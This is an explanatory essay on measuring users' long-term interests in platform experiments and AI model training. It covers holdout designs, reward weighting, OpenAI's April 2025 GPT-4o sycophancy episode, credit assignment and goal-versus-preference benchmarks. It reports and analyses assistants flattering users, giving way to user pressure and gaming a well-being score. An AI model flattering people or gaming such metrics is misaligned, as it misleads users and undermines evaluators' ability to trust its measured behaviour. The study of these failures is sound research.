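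The participants thought that early and late effects seldom have opposite signs. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared a surrogate index's predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with effects measured on day 63. The two led to the same conclusion in about 95% of cases. But of the changes that the later data would have justified launching, the index identified only 79% by one count and 65% by another. The high agreement may partly reflect experiments with no clear effect at either date.

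This is weak evidence about well-being, since the outcomes were mostly retention and other business measures, and 63 days is a short time. Participants also thought that reversals were more common in a few areas, including changes to the quality of content. The table lists some of the long experiments that Sigerson and colleagues collected.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed ranking terms for quality, including those against clickbait | Impressions up by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
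| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Pinterest added badges | 7% more daily users | Effect down to 2.5% |

A company that judged the first three by early activity would have made the wrong decision. They are also the kind of change that a developer concerned with long-term interests would study most, so a general finding that reversals are rare offers limited reassurance. The record is probably incomplete, because companies usually stop experiments that start badly and never learn how they would have ended.

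Short tests can also get the size of an effect badly wrong. On social media, changes in ranking take around a month to show half their eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve with half-life h, the share visible after t days is 1 − 2^(−t/h). With a half-life of about 30 days, a one-week test would capture about 15% of the final effect and a two-week test about 28%.

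### How Google measured learned blindness to advertisements

Google's advertising team wanted to know whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, teaches them to ignore ads in general. Running a test for months isn't enough to answer this, because people who see more ads also click differently in response to what is on the page that day. This immediate difference varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and it can hide the much smaller effect of what people have learned.

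*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. One is a *post-period*, in which Google shows both groups the same advertisements again after the test. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the groups saw earlier, but Google can't measure this difference until the test is over.

The other solution adds a second group that gets the new version, with different people in it each day. These people have seen the old version on nearly every previous day. On any day, the company can compare them with people who have had the new version for months. Both groups see the same kind of page, so the difference between them shows how much the long-term group has learned so far.

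The team followed ten changes this way. People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along exponential curves with the same learning rate. Each study usually took about three months, so even Google had few cases for building a model to predict the long-term effect. The results still led the company to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

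An assistant's developer could use the same design. It could give one group of users a warm assistant and another group a neutral one for six months, then give both groups the same assistant for two weeks. Any difference in how the groups used it would show what they had learned from the earlier version. But Google's case was unusually easy, because its long-term outcome was a click, which it could record for everyone, and it lost money when users ignored advertisements. A developer's logs don't record when a user loses a friend, and the developer may not lose any money when it happens.

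### Surveys at YouTube and a new goal at Facebook

In 2012, YouTube began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run. The company later started asking some viewers what they thought of particular videos. It trained a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would respond, and used the predictions in its ranking.

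*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the seven platforms at an earlier workshop were using surveys about individual items. Random sampling gives these surveys an advantage over clicks, most of which come from a small minority of users. But the answers are hard to predict, and at one platform predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, explaining about 4% of the variation. Because people tend to give 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, a YouTube survey offered several grades of praise, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Several platforms found that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention.

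In 2018, Facebook changed the goal of its ranking to "meaningful social interactions" and kept a holdout group, a random set of users who didn't get the change. The new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users held out for six months and users who got the change. If half of the respondents were in the holdout group, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so a substantial average effect on individual users is unlikely.

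That result doesn't rule out harm from the outrage the change rewarded, because if politics became angrier, the holdout group was exposed to that too. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

Cunningham and colleagues report similarly small measured effects for other ranking changes, which typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Narrower outcomes are easier to change. One platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but could hardly change teenagers' general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative comparison with others fell by 2%, while well-being didn't change. Specific experiences like these may be the most useful intermediate signals for developers, between clicks and life-satisfaction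 scores, if longer studies confirm that they matter.

Using signals of quality in ranking often helps the business too. Many workshop participants had found that highly engaging content tends to be lower quality, and they generally believed that giving weight to quality increases long-term retention. A chronological feed is a poor substitute for ranking with quality signals. When Facebook and Instagram switched some users to a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the usual ranking already included some measures of quality.

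### The Georgetown proposal

In March 2025, researchers and former platform employees convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, proposed rules that would make platforms rank content for "long-term user value". The institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines this as users' deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences. Its preferred evidence is the choices people make in their controls and settings. Without that evidence, a platform can use the accounts people follow, surveys, or predictions based on them. If many users regret their time on a platform or report a loss of self-control, the platform is probably failing by this standard.

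The full report, *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), proposes requiring platforms to disclose what their rankings give weight to and how they evaluate the teams that design those rankings. Platforms would also have to offer every user at least one feed optimised for long-term value, and make such a feed the default for minors. A platform that didn't know what minors value in the long term would have to give them a feed without personalisation. Free-speech law leaves more room for such rules outside the United States, and there the default would cover users of all ages.

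Platforms would also have to start a new holdout experiment each year and run it for at least 12 months. The holdout group would keep the product as it was at the start, apart from changes made only to prevent direct harm. The platform would publish how the two groups compared on retention, survey answers and broader measures such as well-being. An independent auditor would check the experiment, because a company could neglect the old version to make the new one look better. This would reward companies for a year of good decisions without forcing them to reveal each product change. But the result would cover hundreds of changes at once, so it couldn't show which ones caused any harm.

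Long holdouts are feasible but uncommon. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a nine-year experiment at Facebook that used a holdout group to study the effects of advertising. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, most platforms don't run holdouts longer than a business quarter. Setting aside enough users is a burden for a small platform.

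The evidence that the proposal ranks highest is also the scarcest. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on most platforms, at most a few per cent of users use controls other than following. Defaults also affect what users choose. An internal Meta document reports that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default, so the two figures can't both reflect settled preferences. Following an account is a clearer choice, but a person may have made it years ago and never reconsidered it.

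A bigger weakness is that the proposal lets each platform decide how to measure long-term value. Moehring and colleagues mention daily use as one possible measure, so a company could comply by optimising for return visits. The definition also doesn't cover interests that users don't have in mind. For example, someone who has come to prefer a chatbot to her friends may set her controls to match that preference and not regret it.

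Some states had already legislated on parts of the problem when the report appeared. Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act of 2024, which is close to some of the report's proposals, requires platforms to disclose how they weigh quality and users' explicit preferences against engagement. They must also disclose experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. Laws in California and New York instead limit the personal data that platforms can use to shape minors' feeds. In late 2024, a federal court let California's restrictions on feeds take effect, distinguishing rankings that express a point of view from those that only maximise time spent. This may leave room for rules on what a feed optimises, though courts have blocked several broader state laws.

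The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders, and the largest platforms to offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. Moehring and colleagues think such options can backfire because few people find them, and if those who do soon switch back, a company can claim that users prefer ranking by engagement.

Some platforms have moved towards the proposal's idea of value. Pinterest surveys users about qualities such as inspiration and relevance, and uses the answers to evaluate new ranking models before launch. The dating app Hinge asks users whether they met their match in person and how the date went, because the answers are much closer than swipes to what users wanted from the app.

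### Is coming back a good sign?

Retention, the share of users who keep returning, is the long-term outcome platforms use most often. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray argues that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. Retention also reflects annoyances that don't show up in a single session, which is why Facebook eventually saw the harm from clickbait in its retention data. A company can measure retention for every user without surveying anyone. Where people pay for a subscription, it also reflects a fairly deliberate decision to renew.

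But people also return from habit, or because everyone else is there. The students who would have paid to remove TikTok from their campus were regular users of it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user keeps coming back until her visits are worth nothing to her on average, so any fall in her welfare before that point wouldn't show up in retention. And some products succeed when people stop using them. Hinge advertises itself as designed to be deleted, and a tutoring assistant may have worked when the student can write without it.

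A lasting drop in retention is therefore better evidence of a problem than a rise is of a benefit. A drop gives the developer reason to ask the users who left whether they were disappointed or no longer needed the product. When retention rises, the developer can ask returning users whether they had meant to come back and whether they are glad they did. Neither check replaces surveys of well-being in a long experiment, but a developer can do both within weeks.

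Assistants pose a further difficulty because companies replace the underlying models so often. By the time a developer learns how January's users felt in July, it may have launched a new model, and the old relation between use and well-being may no longer hold. A holdout group kept on the old model would miss every improvement in accuracy. The developer could instead choose one policy, such as how readily the assistant agrees with its users, randomly assign people to different levels of it, and keep those levels fixed across successive models. After a year, the findings about that policy might still apply to the next model.

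## Writing long-term interests into training and product rules

Suppose a year-long trial finds that people are better off with an assistant that agrees with them less readily. The developer still has to apply this finding to the next model. It can revise the principles the model learns from, the instructions for raters, the reward model, the training on long conversations, the tests before release, or the product around the model. Any of these revisions can fail to reflect the finding.

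Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who repeatedly asks an assistant how to interpret someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the assistant answers that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, but over several weeks the answers can keep the user from facing the situation honestly. A test that scores one reply at a time won't detect this effect.

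### Written principles

A developer can turn written principles into training data. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. In constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers against the principles, and the developer trains on the results. One sentence in the principles about unhealthy reliance can then affect replies to messages that no rater has seen.

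Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists what Claude should consider when somebody asks for help: what the person wants right now, their deeper goals, the standards they haven't mentioned, their right to decide about their own life, and their well-being. Well-being includes the user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, unless they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

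Anthropic mostly gives Claude reasons instead of fixed rules, because it believes that narrow training can have broad effects. If it trained Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn to put protecting itself above meeting people's needs. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and gives no data for it.

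OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose February 2025 version allowed the assistant to push back politely when a request went against the user's best interests. In its summary of that version, OpenAI wrote that models should help people make their own best decisions and give critical feedback when appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a rule called "No other objectives", which commits the company to benefiting users and rules out revenue and unhelpful time on the site as goals.

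OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) covers the whole product. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects people to subscribe if ChatGPT helps them.

| Issue | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec and 2025 statement |
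|---|---|---|
| Long-term interests | Give them appropriate weight alongside immediate ones | Push back politely when a request runs against them |
| Engagement | Be engaging only as a trusted friend is | Don't judge success by time or clicks, but treat return visits as a sign of usefulness |
| Reliance | Accept it if the user would endorse it on reflection | Improve the detection of distress and suggest breaks in long sessions |
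| Personal decisions | Respect the user's right to decide about their own life | Help the user think a break-up through without giving the answer |
| Revenue | Commercial success supports the company's mission | Revenue isn't a goal for the model, but helpful service should win subscriptions |

Anthropic's test for reliance is close to informed preference, so it has the same weakness, which is that an assistant can change what its user would endorse. OpenAI's test is easier to measure, but return visits can reflect habit as well as usefulness.

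Both approaches still require weighing principles against each other. Respecting the man's choices might mean answering his question about the romantic signals again, while avoiding an unhealthy pattern might mean pointing out how often he asks it. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that when principles conflict, a model that applies them becomes a moral judge whose reasoning people can't inspect. This is true whether company staff write the principles or members of the public do, as in Collective Constitutional AI.

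A principle may also not affect a user's conversations with Claude. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, as long as they follow Anthropic's policies. For instance, Anthropic says Claude should follow an instruction to avoid emotionally difficult topics. The constitution also doesn't fully cover some models built for specialised uses, and Anthropic acknowledges that even where it applies, Claude may not always behave as it describes.

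*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against written specifications. One model wrote prompts to test each statement, the audited model answered them, and a third model judged whether the answers complied. Anthropic's models followed the specifications most closely. But the audit's main measure used each developer's own models as judges. If a developer's training has led its models to rate flattery as kindness, its judge may make the same mistake.

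### Raters and reward models

Instead of asking raters which reply is better, developers could also ask whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites him to consider the other person's perspective, and offers emotional support without endorsing his account. Anderson and colleagues consider such markers the easiest signal of long-term benefit to collect, because raters can score them on a single reply. By these standards, asking the man what he would like to find out from the other person would score higher than reassuring him again.

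These markers rest on psychological theory, and Anderson and colleagues say researchers still need to check them against outcomes that matter. They are also easy to imitate. A model that earns points for inviting another perspective may learn to end every answer with "How do you think they feel?", including answers to people describing abuse.

The reward model then has to combine such scores with others. OpenAI trains its models on several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users. The weights matter as much as the signals. Suppose the main signal rates a candid reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up ratings favour the flattering reply by 0.4. If the ratings get a quarter of the weight, the candid reply still leads:

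0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05

Now suppose another change, perhaps to the model's memory, cuts the candid reply's lead on the main signal from 0.2 to 0.12. By itself, this change still leaves the candid reply ahead. With both changes, the result is 0.75 × 0.12 − 0.25 × 0.4 = −0.01, so training begins to favour flattery, which a developer who tests each change separately will miss.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

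Something like this may have happened in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. OpenAI said each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own.

The OpenAI safety checks that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had no specific test for it yet. The expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from its automated tests and user trial than to the testers' vaguer doubts.

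The trial with users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. The new model had trained on the same kind of rating, so good ratings in the trial were not fully independent evidence. They partly confirmed that the training had worked, but couldn't show whether it had the right goal.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough of the model's behavior to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

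OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had described a new set of prompts for testing how well models follow each principle. The written commitment failed because nobody had made compliance a condition of release. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers test some models earlier.

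These changes should help with faults that people can notice in a conversation. An update that made users slightly less likely to call their friends would be much harder to catch, because each reply could look normal on its own. OpenAI also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but its statements about the episode don't explain how it would measure this.

### Which reply deserves the credit

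Suppose the man tells the developer after three months that he regrets how he handled the relationship. He has had 60 conversations with the assistant, each with ten replies. The developer wants to train the model to avoid whatever contributed to his regret, but his one answer doesn't show how much each of the 600 replies contributed. Working this out is called the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose that constant reassurance, compared with constant candour, lowers well-being by 0.3 standard deviations over the three months, and that every reply contributes equally. One reply then accounts for 0.0005 standard deviations. Detecting its effect would take 64 million users per arm by the usual formula, 16/d². If the developer gave some users a reassuring assistant for the whole period and others a candid one, it would need only about 180 per arm. The developer would then learn which policy to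 prefer, but not which replies lowered well-being.

Anderson and colleagues argue that training therefore drifts towards whatever feedback is plentiful, such as immediate ratings. One remedy they propose is a value model, which predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The developer can use changes in this prediction to reward each reply at once, through a technique called potential-based shaping. If Φ(s) is the predicted outcome when a conversation has reached point s, the bonus for a reply that takes it to s′ is

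F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the weight given to the next step relative to the current one. Let γ be 1, and let Φ be the predicted chance that the man ends the conversation with a clearer view of his situation. It starts at 0.4. A reassuring reply lowers it to 0.3, for a bonus of −0.1, and a candid question then raises it to 0.6, for a bonus of +0.3. The developer sets Φ to zero once the conversation ends, so the last bonus is −0.6.

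The bonuses add up to −0.4 no matter what the assistant says in between, so it can't raise its total by upsetting the user and then comforting him. The developer rewards the actual outcome separately, and that reward still determines which conversations score best, but the bonuses give the model useful feedback earlier.

Developers who use shaping still have to choose which outcome to reward. If the value model learned to predict a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation, shaping would only train the assistant to pursue approval more efficiently. Like the surrogate index, shaping also depends on early signs continuing to predict later outcomes.

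The option that takes the most time and work is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that leave people with less regret. This avoids having to decide how much each reply contributed, but someone has to wait for the outcomes and collect them.

Simulating the consequences of advice avoids the wait for real ones. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed evaluators plausible consequences of a piece of advice before asking them to rate it. An assistant can earn a good rating by making a purchase sound better than it is, but this works less well if the evaluator first learns that the product lacks a feature the buyer needed. In experiments on shopping, restaurants and online courses, training on this hindsight feedback served users' aims better than ordinary RLHF, including when people did the evaluating. The researchers also give a theoretical argument that the method helps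 even if the AI simulates the consequences itself. However, the discovery of a missing feature is much easier to simulate than the next three weeks of a romantic relationship.

Developers can also reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues had a model play the user to simulate how a conversation might continue after each reply, then scored the results. This scoring could reward the assistant for asking a clarifying question early, even if the question was less satisfying than an answer. In a study with 201 people, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. These gains apply to work on a shared task and don't extend to anything that happens after the conversation ends.

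To learn how users fare in the long term, developers have to ask them. Anderson and colleagues recommend follow-up surveys, sent days or weeks later to users who opt in. Developers would first use the answers only to evaluate models, and would train on them once researchers had validated them. The surveys could ask about the decision the user was facing, and separate studies could use established scales of life satisfaction. The work is a position paper and reports no experiments with such surveys, so it is still unclear how well they would work as a training signal.

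Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that an assistant's memory could store a user's long-term projects separately from passing requests and give the projects priority. For the man in the example, it might record that he wants to stop seeking reassurance. But the assistant would also learn from this memory what he likes to hear, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

### A mode that people choose

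Product rules can change behaviour without retraining the model. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its published example shows a question about whether this is a good time to stop, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Such a reminder takes little work to add and leaves the decision to the user. But it depends on session length, which is weakly related to harm in the studies so far, and the man could get his daily reassurance in two minutes without seeing a reminder.

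Anderson and colleagues want providers to go further and offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised and evaluated for long-term well-being. They argue that the current default makes the assistant a compliant *concierge* that does what the user asks unless a safety rule prevents it. They also want users to be able to choose a *collaborator* that thinks a problem through with them or a *coach* that challenges them when it matters. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user should be able to overrule it or change the mode.

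The coach has to behave differently over time, because a sterner tone would not solve the man's problem. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the system look for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. It could then slow the conversation down, point out the pattern, or ask whether the user wants another mode, before suggesting outside support. This addresses the harm more directly than a timer does, but it requires monitoring people's most private conversations for signs of trouble.

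Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. One is that ordinary preference training produces the most usable assistants, and a model concerned with well-being would seem intrusive. They reply that ordinary preference training can remain the default and suits tasks such as coding and summarising. This makes the proposal easier to accept, but it leaves most people with the assistant that the paper criticises.

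Others object that long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to measure. The paper answers that companies already optimise, without outside checks, for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives. This is a good argument against treating the status quo as neutral, but data on long-term outcomes is still more sensitive, since a record of what somebody regrets about a marriage reveals more than a count of visits.

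They respond to the charge of paternalism by offering users choice, reasons and the right to overrule the assistant. They accept that defaults and labels can still steer people. For example, a user may choose differently if an option is labelled "coach" rather than "critic". They say auditors should examine these defaults and labels.

The last objection is that developers could do all this through product design, without changing training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep working against the product's rules, and that later optimisation may weaken those rules. The GPT-4o episode gives this some support, because changing the standing instructions mitigated the problem but OpenAI still had to replace the model. But if training matters this much, their own plan becomes harder to carry out, because a provider would have to train and test the well-being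 mode separately, at considerable cost, for what might be a small share of its users.

People who choose a coaching mode probably already want to change, so comparing them with other users would overstate the mode's benefits. A provider could instead offer the mode to a random half of users and compare the two halves, counting everyone who was offered it, whether or not they switched it on.

### Tests that set a goal against a wish

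A developer needs to know whether an assistant will keep supporting a user's goal when the user argues against it. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, built GoalPref-Bench to test this. It contains 250 scenarios from areas such as health and finance, with details written by GPT-4o. Each includes a long-term goal, a conflicting preference and reasons to favour either. In one, a person wants to avoid injury while getting fit but prefers extreme workouts to gradual progress.

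In the longer conversations, Qwen3 235B played both the assistant and a user who objected in each of ten rounds. After every round, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the assistant still supported the goal. Each further round multiplied the odds that the assistant had switched to the user's preference by about 1.4. At that rate, an assistant that switched 2% of the time in the first round would do so about a third of the time in the tenth. Telling the assistant about the user's personality and background made no detectable difference. But when the simulated user supported its objections with invented personal experiences, the odds of switching were about 4.6 times as high as with generic objections.

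GoalPref-Bench's scoring is open to dispute. Its scenarios define the user's goal as what they really need, so an assistant fails if it switches to serving their preference instead. But a person who has heard the risks of extreme workouts and still wants them after ten rounds may have made a decision. Anthropic wants Claude to voice its concerns about a request and then respect the user's wishes, and an assistant that did this could score badly. A better test would distinguish an assistant that helps while standing by its assessment of the risks from one that starts to claim the workouts are safe.

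Kelley and Riedl also compared replies from nine models with and without a description of the user. On personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%. In debates, it was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4%. The researchers think that personal details make a model play its role more strongly, so that an adviser challenges users more and a peer gives way more. This fits the idea of letting users choose a role explicitly, but the researchers did not assign the roles in these tests, and a debate about biofuels differs from a request for advice in many ways besides the model's role.

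Tests of well-being are at an early stage. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the Flourishing AI Benchmark mostly scores answers to single questions. MoReBench uses rubrics written by experts to assess how a model reasons about moral problems under five ethical frameworks. Both can show whether a model can recognize good advice. A model might score well on both and still give the man his daily reassurance, since each request is harmless by itself. Anderson and colleagues therefore want tests in which the same person returns many times, and want developers to repeat them after every major update.

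Simulated users make such tests affordable. They can show that an assistant gives way under a certain kind of pressure, and whether a new version does so more or less under identical conditions, but not how many real people apply that pressure or how their lives go afterwards. Simulated users also tend to drift out of character in long conversations, as Kelley and Riedl acknowledge, which is a particular problem when testing for slow effects.

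Model judges are useful for spotting features of a reply, such as whether it endorses a risky plan. They are less reliable for measuring the rate of a rare fault. Suppose an assistant abandons its user's goal in 5% of replies, and the judge misclassifies 10% of those replies and 10% of the rest. The measured rate will be 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%. If the next version halves the true rate, the measured rate will fall only to 12%. Developers can correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

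People can check how a judge reads a reply, but the user may read it differently. Kelley and Riedl note that real users may take warm, hedged language for agreement even when the content disagrees with them. A judge could therefore give full marks to a reply that supports the man's feelings and questions his hopes, even though he reads it as confirming those hopes. Asking users what they think the assistant advised would reveal this within minutes.

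### When the well-being score becomes the target

Suppose a provider launches a well-being mode and judges it by how many users regret a decision four weeks later. The assistant could improve this score by helping people decide well, but also by talking them into feeling good about whatever they did or steering them away from anything bold. Since people tend to regret actions more in the short term and missed chances more in the long term, a four-week score would reward advice to do nothing. For example, a man who took that advice and never asked another person how they felt would report no regrets until much later.

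A score can mislead even if no model learns to exploit it. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an assistant that are all equally good for people, and measures the effect of each with a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations. By chance, the highest-scoring version will appear about 0.09 standard deviations better than average, which is as large as many effects in chatbot trials. The developer should therefore measure that version again with new users before announcing an improvement.

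A developer should also keep some measures out of training to detect when the training score rises but nothing else does. These measures should differ in kind from the training signal. If a model trains on in-app surveys, for instance, reports from users' friends would be a better check than another in-app survey. Standard tests can miss harm, as they did in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

Commercial incentives affect which of these checks a company will pay for. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when people would benefit from less of it. A company that charges by use earns money from the man's daily question. If he pays a flat monthly fee, however, each question costs the company a little, and it gains from resolving his problem quickly as long as he renews. OpenAI's claim that its goals match its users' is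 therefore more plausible for a subscriber with many uses for ChatGPT than for someone who subscribes mainly for company.

Anderson and colleagues would require providers that market a well-being mode to disclose what each mode optimises for and how they evaluate it. They also want regular reports on whether new versions have become more affirming or more withholding. Disclosure wouldn't stop a company from choosing a flattering measure, but it would let outsiders rerun the same scenarios and compare the results.

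Users may resist the change. Anderson and colleagues point out that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and complained again when it became colder. A company that finds slow harm in a popular model may have to withdraw something its users love because of average effects that none of them can see in their own lives. OpenAI's promise to block a launch despite good user trials is a partial precedent. It applies before people have grown attached to a model, when withholding it is easiest for the company.
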